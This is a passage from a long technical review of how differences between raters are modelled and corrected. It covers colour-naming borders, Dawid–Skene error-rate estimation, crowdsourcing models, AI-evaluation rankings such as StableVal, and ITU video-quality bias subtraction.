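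But these differences don't closely match differences in how colours look. The ratio of long- to medium-wavelength cones can be ten times higher in one person than in another, far too large a difference to explain the modest disagreements about pure hues. According to *Seeing through another's eyes* (Simoncelli and Webster, 2024), colour appearance depends neither on this ratio nor on the density of the pigments in front of the retina. Emery and Webster explain in *Individual differences and their implications for color perception* that the visual system compensates for much of the variation in the eye's sensitivity.

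Language is another likely cause of disagreement about the border, even among native speakers of the same language. When Lindsey and Brown let people name colours with any single word, some divided the blue-green region into green and blue, while others put teal between them. When a form offers only "green" and "blue", someone who normally says "teal" has to call teal colours one or the other.

Differences in how people see colours seem to contribute only a little to differences in how they name them. Emery and colleagues asked their observers what percentages of red, green, blue and yellow they saw in each hue. A person's departures from the average on this task correlated at only 0.28 with their own departures in naming, and at about zero with other people's. Simoncelli and colleagues mathematically adjusted the colours to cancel differences in appearance, but people agreed no better on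 the names afterwards.

Some apparent differences between raters come from their screens. The Guardian (2024) reported on an online blue-or-green test by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, who compared answers from before and after 6 pm and found a clear difference. Night modes make screens redder in the evening, so blues look greener. When raters work at home, an estimated border depends on both the rater and the device, and may change when the rater gets a new phone.

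### Borders that move with the colours shown

A border can also move within minutes. Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026), in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, tested this with a game in which players held a blue saber in one hand and a green one in the other. Cubes with a coloured stripe flew towards them, and they had to hit each cube with the saber that best matched its stripe. Each 16-minute block gave about 840 answers. The researchers fitted a psychometric function to these answers and took the 50% point as the border.

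In the first experiment, 20 people played three blocks with seven hues each. One block replaced the baseline block's bluest hue with a greener one, and another did the reverse. Neighbouring hues were 1.5 just-noticeable differences apart (a just-noticeable difference is the smallest that people can reliably detect), so the centres of the two shifted sets were 3 apart. A fixed border would not have moved between these sets, and one that depended only on the colours shown would have moved by 3. On average, borders moved by about 1.5, half of that distance.

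This is a range effect, a shift of judgements towards the middle of the range that people have recently seen. Three follow-up experiments ruled out some simpler explanations:

- With ten new players, the researchers balanced the two categories so that players would use both sabers equally often. The borders still moved partway.
- In the first two experiments the sabers had changed colour along with the stripes, so players might simply have been matching colours. With 20 new players the researchers kept the sabers the same in every block and never showed a stripe that matched one exactly. The shift remained.
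- Ten others sorted hues that were all green, with no border between colour names among them. Their dividing line moved partway too.

Across the experiments, everyone's border moved part of the way, but how far it moved varied from person to person. Aizenman and colleagues suggest that people combine what they see with an expectation based on the colours they have been shown, and that some rely on the expectation more than others.

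The players had to match almost one colour a second and never had to name them. Someone who takes time to decide whether a colour is "blue" may have a steadier border, so half is probably a better guide to quick judgements than to careful labelling. Still, Forder and colleagues were concerned enough about range effects on colour naming to test only the three colours that mattered for their experiment.

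Practice can also move borders. In *Color discrimination repetition distorts color representations*, Horiuchi and Nagai (2024) trained people for five days to spot small differences around a single colour. In the first experiment, 17 people trained on a pink, and the border between pink and purple moved towards that pink. Among those who practised one of the two kinds of colour difference, the border between orange and pink also moved towards it. Both shifts reduced the range of hues that counted as pink.

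A second experiment compared ten people trained on the pink with ten trained on a blue-green from the opposite side of the hue circle. Both groups took the same tests, but several borders moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the training caused the shifts. The evidence on the border between blue and green is weak. In the group trained on blue-green, that border moved only marginally closer to the trained colour, perhaps because it was already nearby. It moved significantly in the pink group, which is harder to explain. The groups were small and the participants used laptops at home, so the general finding that practice can shift borders is more convincing than the result for any one border.

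### Raters who see different batches

A rater's border between blue and green, relative to those of other people who see the same colours, is fairly stable over several days, though far from fixed. Its absolute position is less stable because it depends partly on the other items in the batch. People's borders shift by different amounts when the range of colours changes, so two raters with similar borders could swap order.

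A simple model shows how much this matters when raters get different items. Suppose that a rater's border in any batch is halfway between their usual border and the centre of the batch, in line with the average shift in the game, and that σ is again 5:

| Rater | Usual border | Centre of batch | Border in this batch | Chance of calling hue 50 green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, same batch as B | 45 | 50 | 47.5 | 31% |
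| B, same batch as A | 55 | 50 | 52.5 | 69% |
| A, mostly blue batch | 45 | 60 | 52.5 | 69% |
| B, mostly green batch | 55 | 40 | 47.5 | 31% |

When raters A and B share a batch, B is more willing to say "green". When A gets the bluer items and B the greener ones, A becomes more willing than B to say it. An analyst who compared their answers to the same patch from these two batches would conclude that A uses "green" more broadly, although A is usually stricter.

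The mix of items can affect moral judgements as well. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. When unethical requests became rare, people began to judge innocuous requests unethical. A rater whose batch contains few harmful comments may start to mark milder ones as harmful. Feedback can reverse the effect. People who learn after each answer whether they were right tend to use the rare label more sparingly.

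The easiest safeguard is to shuffle the items before dividing them into batches, so that every batch has a similar range and a similar share of each category. If that isn't possible, the analyst can include the same borderline items in every batch and use them to estimate each rater's border under the conditions they worked in.

Using a separate calibration session to correct for differences between raters can make those differences larger. Suppose A and B first label a common set centred on 50. A's border is at 47.5 and B's is at 52.5, so the analyst moves A's border up by 5 to match B's. But in the batches they label afterwards, A's border is 5 units above B's before any correction, so the correction widens the gap to 10.

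## Medical assessments: estimating each rater's error rates without an answer key

Before an operation, an anaesthetist grades how fit the patient is for anaesthesia. Colleagues who read the same record may choose different grades, and often nobody can find out who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates from the grades alone.

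In their example, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and gave a grade from 1 to 4. Four graded every form once, and the fifth graded every form three times, several weeks apart, for a total of 7 × 45 = 315 grades. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to the same data with modern software. The estimates below are theirs.

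### A table of errors for each rater

In the colour studies, a rater's lasting habit was where they placed a border. When labels are categories, a confusion matrix can describe the habit, using a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the rater might give. Each cell holds the probability that the rater gives the column's label when the row's label is true. For patients whose true grade is 1, the anaesthetist who graded three times gives a 1 in an estimated 86% of cases, a 2 in 10%, a 3 in 2% and a 4 in 2%.

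A severe or lenient rater has a lopsided matrix, with more errors on one side of the correct grade than on the other. In Pullin and colleagues' second example, five dentists looked for decay in X-rays of teeth. All five called 1,880 of the teeth healthy. The fifth dentist alone saw decay in another 789, while the fourth alone saw it in 43 and the third alone in 23. In the fitted matrices, the first four dentists are very accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth is much better on decayed teeth than on healthy ones. A low threshold for calling a tooth decayed would produce the fifth dentist's pattern.

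The matrix is flexible because no row constrains another, but this also means there are many parameters to estimate. With four grades, each row has three free parameters, which makes 12 for each anaesthetist and 60 for all five. A model with a single offset per rater would have only five.

### Guess, estimate, re-weight, repeat

If the true grades were known, an analyst could fill in each matrix by counting. If the matrices were known, the analyst could work out the probable true grades. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between the two:

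1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treating the guesses as correct, estimate how common each label is and fill in each rater's matrix.
3. Use these estimates to calculate, for each item, the probability of each possible true label.
4. Return to step 2, but count each item in proportion to its probabilities. Stop when the estimates no longer change.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' theorem:

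P(true label is k, given the ratings) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Here π(k) is the share of items whose true label is k, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the probability that rater 1 gives label y₁ to such an item. The analyst computes this product for every possible true label k and divides each product by their sum.

Suppose the labels are yes and no, and the current estimate is that 30% of items are truly yes. Rater A says yes to 90% of the items that are truly yes and 30% of those that are truly no. Rater B is stricter and says yes to 60% and 5%, respectively. If A says yes and B says no, the product is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.108 for a true yes and 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.1995 for a true no. The probability of a true yes is 0.108/0.3075 = 0.35. If both say yes, it is 0.162/0.1725 = 0.94.

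With 200 items, the step might look like this:

| A's label | B's label | Items | Probability of a true yes | Expected number of true yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40 | 0.94 | 37.6 |
| yes | no | 50 | 0.35 | 17.6 |
| no | yes | 10 | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| no | no | 100 | 0.03 | 2.5 |

The last column adds up to 61.9, so the new estimate of the share of true yeses is 61.9/200 = 31%. A said yes to 55.1 of these expected yeses (37.6 + 17.6, added before rounding), or 89%. The other 34.9 items that A marked yes count as errors, and they make up 25% of the 138.1 expected noes. B's rates become 68% and 6%. The analyst then recalculates the probabilities with the new rates.

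The middle two rows would be ties under a majority vote. The model treats a yes from B alone as stronger evidence than a yes from A alone, because B rarely says yes when the correct answer is no.

Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". No round makes the observed ratings less probable, but two problems remain. One is that two raters are too few. Their yes and no answers give only three independent numbers (the shares of the four answer combinations, which must add up to 1), while the model has five unknowns, so many sets of error rates fit equally well. Three raters who label every item give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two raters, both language models. It took its starting values from 400 items that people had labelled and used priors that favoured accurate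 raters. With so few raters, these choices can determine the estimated error rates.

The other problem is that swapping the names of the true labels doesn't change how well the model fits the records. The same ratings would be exactly as probable if 70% of items were truly yes, A said yes to 30% of those and 90% of the rest, and B's rates were swapped as well. Bessel had the same difficulty with Walbeck's star timings, where different true times explained one set of records. Starting from a majority vote selects the solution in which most raters are mostly right. This assumption is usually sensible, but the ratings can't be used to check it.

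### Thin rows

For 40 of the 45 patients, the refitted model leaves almost no doubt about the grade. Patient 3 is one of the exceptions, with a 60% chance of being a 2 and a 40% chance of being a 1. The anaesthetists' most common errors are one grade off. Pullin and colleagues also tried a simpler model that treats all wrong grades as equally likely, and their figures show it predicting the ratings worse, by 11.7 units of log probability with a standard error of 3.2. (Their text says that the simpler model did slightly better, but the numbers point the other way.)

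The matrices are less certain than the patients' grades. The refitted model puts only one of the 45 patients in grade 4, so for an anaesthetist who graded each form once, the bottom row of the matrix is estimated from about one grade. If that grade was correct, the maximum likelihood estimate is that the anaesthetist never misses a grade 4. Pullin and colleagues point out that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 like this. A zero is especially harmful because it lets one rater's vote rule out a label however the others voted.

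They address this by adding imaginary data. By default, each row starts with the equivalent of eight earlier ratings, 60% of them correct. One correct grade out of one then gives (1 + 4.8)/(1 + 8), or about 64%, instead of 100%. This shrinks the estimate towards a value the analyst chose in advance. A hierarchical version of the model instead shrinks each rater's matrix towards the average of the raters in the data. Paun and colleagues compared Bayesian models of annotation in 2018 and found that this version generally predicted better than the original.

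*TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) shows how shrinkage changes trained judges' matrices. The original matrices looked chaotic and varied widely between judges. After shrinkage, the larger an error was, the less often it occurred, as one would expect from trained people. The smoother matrices are more plausible, but there was no answer key to show whether they were more accurate.

### Hard items and careless raters

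Dawid and Skene's model has no place for the difficulty of an item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), added one in a model called GLAD:

P(rater is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only 62% of the time when the ease is 0.25. A negative ability describes someone who tends to give the wrong answer, perhaps on purpose. One number per rater cannot distinguish severity from leniency, because a rater who misses true cases can have the same ability as one who raises false alarms.

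*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) addresses paid online raters who choose labels carelessly to earn more. Its model, MACE, assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true label or "spams", picking from a personal set of favourite labels regardless of the item. A rater who always spams has a confusion matrix with identical rows. Their votes don't affect the estimated true labels, because each vote is equally probable whatever the true label is.

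With only two labels, MACE can score a lenient rater as careless. Rater A from the worked example says yes to 90% of true cases and 30% of false ones. Someone who answers honestly 60% of the time, and otherwise says yes 75% of the time without looking, would have the same rates, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 for true cases and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 for false ones. Either description works equally well for correcting the labels. But an employer who used MACE's trust score to decide whom to pay could punish a diligent rater for having a low threshold for saying yes.

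### Ranking AI systems with uncertain labels

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, applied Dawid and Skene's model to evaluating AI systems. StableVal estimates a confusion matrix for each rater by EM, with some smoothing, then gives each response its expected credit instead of a single label. A response with a 35% chance of being correct gets 0.35 points, whereas a hard label would give it none. A system's score is the average credit of its responses.

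The researchers first tested this on simulated ratings, for which they knew the true scores. The table gives the typical error (the square root of their mean squared error) on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Simulated condition | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, most probable label | StableVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% lenient raters | 0.067 | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| 40% strict raters | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| 40% adversarial raters | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.074 |
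| only 3 labels per item | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.076 |

Modelling the raters helps when many of them are lenient, strict or hostile. But the older practice of choosing the most probable label was more accurate than StableVal in every condition. With three labels per item, StableVal also did worse than a majority vote.

A likely reason is that StableVal uses one prior for all systems. In the worked example, a yes from A and a no from B gave a 35% chance of a true yes. The same two labels should give 65% for a system that is right 60% of the time and 12% for one that is right 10% of the time. Using 35% for both moves their scores closer together. The effect is strongest when each item has few labels, because the prior then has more influence.

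Bonagiri and colleagues mainly aimed for stable rankings. They tested this on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, with 6,710 labels from 65 raters on responses by six early models, including GPT-4 and Llama-13B. When they dropped raters at random, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid–Skene and 0.20 under StableVal. With all raters included, StableVal and majority vote ranked the six models identically, although one model's score rose by 0.144.

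The researchers derived the labels in this test from comparisons between two models' responses, converting a win to "correct", a tie to "partially correct" and a loss to "incorrect". A response that beats a weak one and loses to a strong one therefore gets contradictory labels even if all the raters agree. Raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses, but some of that disagreement may come from which responses were compared, and the statistical model would wrongly attribute it to the raters.

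StableVal showed no advantage on three other datasets. Two of them contained only two systems each, and every method ranked those perfectly consistently. On the third, which had 39 medical summaries and two raters, StableVal was the least stable method (0.59, against 0.50 for each of the other two). This is unsurprising, because two raters are too few to identify the model.

Stability is also a limited goal, because a ranking of systems can be perfectly stable without reflecting their quality, as an alphabetical ranking would be. StableVal's confidence intervals come from resampling the responses while keeping the raters' estimated matrices fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from which raters were used.

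### When errors are not independent

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that Dawid and Skene's model assumes each item has one true label, each rater's behavior stays constant, and a rater's answer depends on the item only through its true label. Under these assumptions, raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

The assumption of constant behaviour can fail even for a rater whose threshold never moves. For example, the stricter of the two readers of online comments marks everything above 1 on the harmfulness scale. If comments above 0 are truly harmful, this reader catches 32% of the harmful comments in the original batch (mean 0, standard deviation 1), 19% in the batch that clusters in the disputed zone, and 67% in the widely spread batch. A confusion matrix estimated on one set of items may therefore be wrong for another.

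The example also breaks the independence assumption, because readers with similar thresholds miss the same borderline comments. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a way to combine scores from AI judges, proves that Dawid and Skene's model is misspecified if true quality is continuous. The model's scores can then stay less accurate than a plain average of the judges' scores, however many items the judges score.

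Repeated ratings by one person raise the same problem. If rater A says yes to an item three times, the model counts the evidence three times and gives a 92% chance of a true yes. But if A has a settled opinion about the item, the repeats add nothing and the chance should stay at 56%. The anaesthetist who graded every form three times may have had settled opinions about some patients too. *BayesPath* (2026), a system in which an AI model identifies tissue from microscope slides, avoids this problem by counting all the votes on one slide as a single observation. It recovered the AI model's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without any labels to learn from.

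Errors that most raters share do the most damage. Suppose five raters are each right 90% of the time and half the items are truly yes. When all five say yes, the model's odds that the answer is yes are 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1. If the five share a misconception about one item in 20, about one unanimous label in 20 will be wrong, and no one could detect this from the ratings alone. In the dentists' data, the 789 disputed teeth might be false alarms by the fifth dentist or early decay that the other four missed, and only a better examination of the teeth could show which. Items with known answers can expose a shared error, as Rogers's artificial stars did for timing, if they include the kind of item that misleads people.

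The model can also treat a sincere minority as unreliable. *ARTICLE* (Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of raters from two warring countries who are asked which side is winning. Suppose three raters come from one country and two from the other, the countries' views differ on 30% of posts, and everyone follows their own country's view 95% of the time. All five are equally consistent, but the model will take the larger group's view as the truth and rate its members about 95% accurate and the other two about 68% accurate (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05).

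The minority can then have less influence than in a simple vote. Suppose one of the three raters in the larger group slips on a disputed post and sides with the other two. The minority view would win a majority vote 3–2. In the model, each vote from the larger group multiplies the odds by 19 (0.95/0.05) and each vote from the smaller group by only 2.1 (0.68/0.32), so the larger group's view still wins by about 4 to 1. If the post has a correct answer and the larger group knows it, this is an improvement. If the question is a matter of opinion, as perspectivists argue many labelling questions are, the model is treating disagreement as a lack of competence.

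Dutta and colleagues propose judging raters by their consistency with themselves. They showed a language model ten of a rater's labels for offensive comments, had it predict the rest, and removed raters whose labels it predicted poorly. The raters they removed differed greatly from those removed by CrowdTruth, which judges raters by their agreement with others. On one dataset, only 18% of the raters removed by either method were removed by both. The language model also predicted the labels of political groups better after these removals than after CrowdTruth's (an F1 score of 0.62 against 0.45 for Democrats on that dataset).

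This comparison favours their method, because the same language model selected the raters and then predicted the group labels. A rater with a coherent view will look inconsistent if the model cannot infer that view from ten examples. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the language model could affect which raters are removed.

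## Video quality scores: subtracting each viewer's bias

Dawid and Skene's method requires a table of error rates for each rater. Engineers who test video quality use only two numbers per rater, and their correction became part of an international standard.

In a typical test, about 24 people watch short video clips and rate each one from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A clip's average rating is its mean opinion score. Companies use these scores to choose between compression methods and to train software that predicts how good a video will look. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes the recommendations that most such tests follow.

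### Average, reject or subtract

The simplest treatment is to average all the scores and rely on the size of the panel to dilute individual differences.

A second treatment is to reject outlying viewers, as in ITU's recommendation BT.500, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023). *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule. For each clip, the analyst flags every score at least two standard deviations from the mean, or about 4.5 if the scores are far from normally distributed. The analyst then discards all of a viewer's scores if at least 5% of them are flagged and the flags are fairly evenly split between high and low. For example, a viewer with 12 flagged scores is rejected if they split 7–5 but not if they split 9–3.

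The rule therefore targets erratic viewers. A harsh viewer gets mostly low flags and stays in the panel, with the harshness uncorrected. The rule can also miss erratic viewers. In a Netflix dataset, a software fault had shuffled four people's scores among the clips. All four had enough flags to be removed, but the rule removed only three because the fourth person's flags were split too unevenly between high and low.

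Rejecting viewers also discards data. *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment* (Janowski and Pinson, 2015) describes a test from the 1990s in which removing 24 of 114 viewers made the averages less precise. With only 90 viewers, the standard deviation of the scores would have had to fall by 11% to keep the averages as precise as before.

The third treatment, from ITU's recommendation P.913, is to keep the viewers and subtract their biases. A viewer's bias here is what earlier sections called an offset. The analyst computes each clip's mean, averages the differences between a viewer's scores and those means, and subtracts the result from all of that viewer's scores. For example:

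| Viewer | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Viewer's mean | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Clip mean | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 3 | 0 |

After the subtraction, A and B both have scores of 2, 3 and 4, while C still has 4, 2 and 3. The severe viewer and the lenient one therefore agree completely, and C disagrees with both.

### Adding inconsistency

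P.913's subtraction gives C as much influence as A or B. Li and colleagues, most of them at Netflix, proposed a model that also estimates how erratic each viewer is:

score = quality of the clip + viewer's bias + viewer's inconsistency × random noise

The noise has a standard normal distribution, so a viewer's inconsistency is the standard deviation of their scores around quality plus bias. The faster of the paper's two solvers works like this:

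1. Start with the clip means and P.913's biases.
2. Subtract the estimated quality and bias from every score. The standard deviation of what remains is the viewer's inconsistency, v.
3. Re-estimate each clip's quality as a weighted average of the bias-subtracted scores, giving each viewer a weight of 1/v².
4. Re-estimate each viewer's bias as the average difference between their scores and the new qualities. Return to step 2 unless the qualities have stopped changing.

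Weighting by 1/v² gives the most precise average when the errors are independent. A viewer twice as inconsistent as another gets a quarter of the weight.

In the example, A's remainders in the first round are −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33, which gives an inconsistency of 0.47. B's inconsistency is also 0.47 and C's is 0.94, so the weights are in the ratio 4:4:1. The new estimate for clip 1 is (4 × 2 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 4)/9 = 2.22.

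| Estimate of quality | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Mean after subtracting biases | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Weighted mean, round 1 | 2.22 | 2.89 | 3.89 |
| Weighted mean, round 2 | 2.02 | 2.99 | 3.99 |

Clips 1 and 2 were tied, but clip 2 is now clearly ahead. The biases stay at −1, +1 and 0 throughout, because they never change when every viewer rates every clip once.

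With so little data, the solver weights A and B too heavily. By the second round, each has 64 times C's weight, and C eventually has no influence, although A and B may have agreed on three clips by luck. The model's likelihood has no maximum when each viewer rates each clip once. If the estimated qualities exactly match one viewer's bias-subtracted scores, the likelihood grows without limit as that viewer's estimated inconsistency approaches zero.

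Starting the solver from the clip means usually leads to a more sensible answer. Li and colleagues simulated scores based on 22 real datasets. The solver's 95% confidence intervals contained the true quality about 92–94% of the time on 21 of them, but only 68% of the time on the other. That dataset's plain averages had by far the widest intervals, which suggests it had few viewers.

### A bias that everyone shares

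Write q for a clip's quality and b for a viewer's bias. For any constant c,

(q + c) + (b − c) = q + b

Adding c to every quality and subtracting it from every bias therefore leaves the predicted scores, the remainders and the likelihood unchanged, so no amount of data can show which version is right. In the example, qualities of 2, 3 and 4 with biases of −1, +1 and 0 predict the same scores as qualities of 3, 4 and 5 with biases of −2, 0 and −1. Bessel's comparison with Walbeck likewise could not establish the true time of a star.

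Li and colleagues require the biases to sum to zero. They argue that bias is relative, so saying that everyone is positively biased is the same as saying that nobody is. This is reasonable if "quality" means the opinion of the average viewer and the panel is a random sample of viewers. Otherwise, the panel's shared bias becomes part of the quality estimates. *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)* (Pérez, Janowski and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which experts scored videos lower than non-experts did, particularly at low bitrates. If a panel consisted only of such experts, their biases would still sum to zero, and the videos' quality estimates would be lower.

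### Why the clip means stay the same

The plain and bias-subtracted means in the example are identical, as they are in any fully crossed design. For each clip, the differences between the viewers' scores and the clip's mean add up to zero. A viewer's bias is the average of their differences over all clips, so the viewers' biases also add up to zero. Subtracting the biases lowers each clip's mean by the average bias, which is zero.

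Subtraction does reduce the spread of the scores around each mean. Janowski and Pinson (2014), in *Subject Bias*, found that it lowered the standard deviation of a clip's scores by 0.035 to 0.167 points on average, depending on the dataset. When they compared all pairs of clips within six high-definition television tests, 2.69% of the pairs became significantly different after the subtraction, and 0.08% stopped being significantly different.

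The test must have been unpaired, treating the two clips' scores as if they came from unrelated people. A paired test compares each viewer's own two scores, so the viewer's bias cancels and subtracting it first would have had no effect.

The narrower intervals are right for comparing clips rated by the same panel, but slightly too narrow for judging whether a clip exceeds a fixed score, because another panel would have a different average bias. Janowski and Pinson put the standard deviation of viewers' biases at 0.34 points. The average bias of 24 viewers has a standard deviation of only 0.34/√24 = 0.07 points, but with three viewers it rises to 0.20.

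Subtracting bias can also increase the spread of scores at the ends of the scale. If three viewers with biases of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 all give an excellent clip a 5, subtracting the biases turns their unanimous scores into 5.5, 5 and 4.5. Janowski and Pinson observed such increases and attributed them to the limits of the scale. Ordinal rating models avoid the problem by treating scores as ordered categories.

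### When viewers see different clips

Subtracting viewers' biases can change the videos' mean scores when not every viewer rates every video. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Rendered Human Avatar Videos in Virtual Reality* (Chen, Saha and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 78 people rated 720 videos, with 26 ratings per video. Each person saw only a third of the videos on average, so a video could score badly because its viewers were harsh raters.

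Suppose two clips both have a quality of 3. Viewers D, E and F have true biases of −1, 0 and +1, and make no random errors. D and E rate clip 1, and E and F rate clip 2. Clip 1 gets a 2 and a 3, and clip 2 gets a 3 and a 4, so their means are 2.5 and 3.5.

P.913's single pass removes only half of this one-point gap. D's harshness has pulled down clip 1's mean, so D's score is only 0.5 below it, and the estimated bias is −0.5 instead of −1. Similarly, F's estimated bias is only +0.5, while E's is correctly 0. Subtracting these gives means of 2.75 and 3.25. If the analyst keeps re-estimating the biases from the new means, with equal weights for all viewers, the gap halves each time and approaches zero. Li and colleagues' solver repeats the step this way.

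The correction works because E rated both clips. Without E, no viewer would link the two clips, and D and F would each have an estimated bias of zero. In general, each group of viewers and clips not connected to the others by any rating has its own undetermined constant.

Pérez and colleagues used linkage to plan tests with very few viewers. They added ten clips to a set of 100 others. The ten came from an earlier test and already had mean scores from 24 people. Comparing a new viewer's scores on those ten with the known means gives an estimate of the viewer's bias relative to the earlier panel. If the viewer's remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7/√10 = 0.22, not much smaller than the typical bias. Repeated ratings reduce the error, and Pérez and colleagues asked everyone to do the whole test ten times.

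### How well the model works

Li and colleagues compared their model with plain averaging, BT.500's rejection, and P.913's subtraction followed by BT.500's rejection. They measured fit with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. Their model had the best value on all 22 datasets.

The new model's advantage over P.913 may come mostly from having fewer parameters. The P.913 version gives each clip its own noise level, so a test with 24 viewers and 168 clips needs 360 parameters, while the new model needs 216. The penalty for the extra 144 parameters is about 0.30 per score, and the new model's lead on the six high-definition tests was 0.08 to 0.24. If BT.500's rule rejected few viewers, the P.913 version fitted the scores from those tests more closely than the new model did.

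Clips differ in how hard they are to rate. In Janowski and Pinson's experiment, the share of scores equal to a clip's most common score ranged from 31% to 93%, and the lowest share was for a clip that cut between scenes of different quality. An earlier version of the model, in Li and Bampis's *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016), included the ambiguity of the content. The 2020 paper dropped it to make the solution faster and more stable. As a result, the standard interval has the same width for every clip in a fully crossed design. Li and colleagues offer a second formula for analysts who want the widths to vary.

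The new model's intervals were also the narrowest on all 22 datasets. In the fourth high-definition test, the average width fell from 0.63 with plain averaging to 0.52 with P.913 and 0.47 with the new model. Plain averaging would need about 80% more viewers to reach 0.47. Viewers' biases in that test ranged unusually widely, from −1.18 to 0.95, so subtracting them could help more there than in most tests. On several datasets, BT.500's rejection produced wider intervals than plain averaging.

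To test resistance to outliers, the researchers shuffled some viewers' scores and measured how much this changed each method's results. The new model's results changed much less than the others'. As the researchers shuffled a growing share of ten viewers' scores, the other methods' errors rose almost in a straight line, while the new model's levelled off. This is good evidence that the model can handle random scores, but the test didn't cover viewers who share a mistaken idea of the task.

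On the Netflix lab dataset, the new model's quality scores were highly consistent with those from BT.500 and P.913. The three methods' scores differed more in crowdsourced tests, where people rate clips online. In one such test, Netflix collected about 290 votes for each of 1,859 clips. Li and colleagues compared each method's scores from all the votes with its scores from a random 10%. The new model's scores changed least, followed by P.913's and then BT.500's.

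The researchers also used an older study in which four laboratories rated each of four sets of clips. The new model's scores generally correlated best across laboratories. Comparing laboratories is a stronger test than the crowdsourcing one, because a method can't do well just by repeating the same viewers' errors. But a correlation isn't affected by constant differences between laboratories, so the result supports the model's relative scores but not its absolute ones.

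None of these tests measures accuracy directly. Pieper and Voran (2026) point out in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* that true quality is never knowable in practice, so researchers have to evaluate alternatives to the mean using simulations and deliberately altered votes.

### Do viewers keep their biases?

Janowski and Pinson tested how consistently 28 people rated 8-second clips over three sessions. The viewers didn't know that some clips appeared three or six times. Even the most consistent viewers departed from their own most common score for a clip 18% of the time, and the least consistent did so half the time.

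Their biases were steadier. Each had a narrow confidence interval, which means that it was much the same from clip to clip. But six of the 28 shifted significantly between sessions. If each viewer was tested once at the 5% level, chance alone would produce only one or two. Pérez and colleagues describe the changes as small enough to ignore. In another test they mention, with 14 sessions of photographs on different topics, only one of 16 viewers had a bias that clearly depended on the session.

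One constant per viewer is therefore a good approximation within an experiment, though these studies don't show whether a viewer's bias stays the same for years. A constant also can't account for some rating habits. Janowski and Pinson occasionally saw viewers who never used the top or bottom category, which affects the slope of their scores as well as the offset.

In Li and colleagues' model, "inconsistency" includes both occasion noise and any lasting rater-by-item pattern, so a viewer with unusual but stable tastes gets less weight, just as a careless one does. The repeated clips help to separate the two. In Janowski and Pinson's data, two sets of scores from one person correlated only slightly better than scores from two different people, which suggests that lasting patterns were small and that the weights would mostly penalise noise. Similarly, three ratings from each of seven viewers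 matched the full panel's averages about as well as one rating from each of 18. On tasks where people's tastes differ more, the same weighting could give too little weight to a consistent minority, as Dawid and Skene's model can.

Janowski and Pinson recommend removing bias when the aim is to compare clips and keeping it when the aim is to study the viewers.

### What the standard prescribes now

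Li and colleagues proposed updating the ITU recommendations, and ITU did so within about a year. The June 2021 edition of P.913 (ITU, 2021) has a clause on improving scores "under challenging test conditions", with reference code in an appendix. According to *zrec robust recovery of mean and percentile opinion scores*, the clause combines bias removal with weighting by inconsistency, and Annex E of a related recommendation, P.910, contains the same procedure. P.913 has a separate clause for the simpler method of only subtracting bias.

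ITU later merged the two documents. Fora Soft, a video software company, says ITU withdrew P.913 in February 2024. The October 2023 edition of P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*, has one clause on screening viewers after a test and another that covers subtracting their biases.

The ITU's 2026 edition of this recommendation, approved on 29 July, has replaced the earlier one. Only registered ITU users can read the text so far, so the public can't check whether the procedures have changed.

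## Summary ratings: separating a rater's severity from a model's quality

Subtracting a rater's bias works poorly near the ends of a scale, where severe and lenient raters often have to give the same score. The many-facet Rasch model avoids this problem by estimating the probability of each score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied it to a well-known set of AI ratings, and their adjusted ranking put two AI models above human writers.

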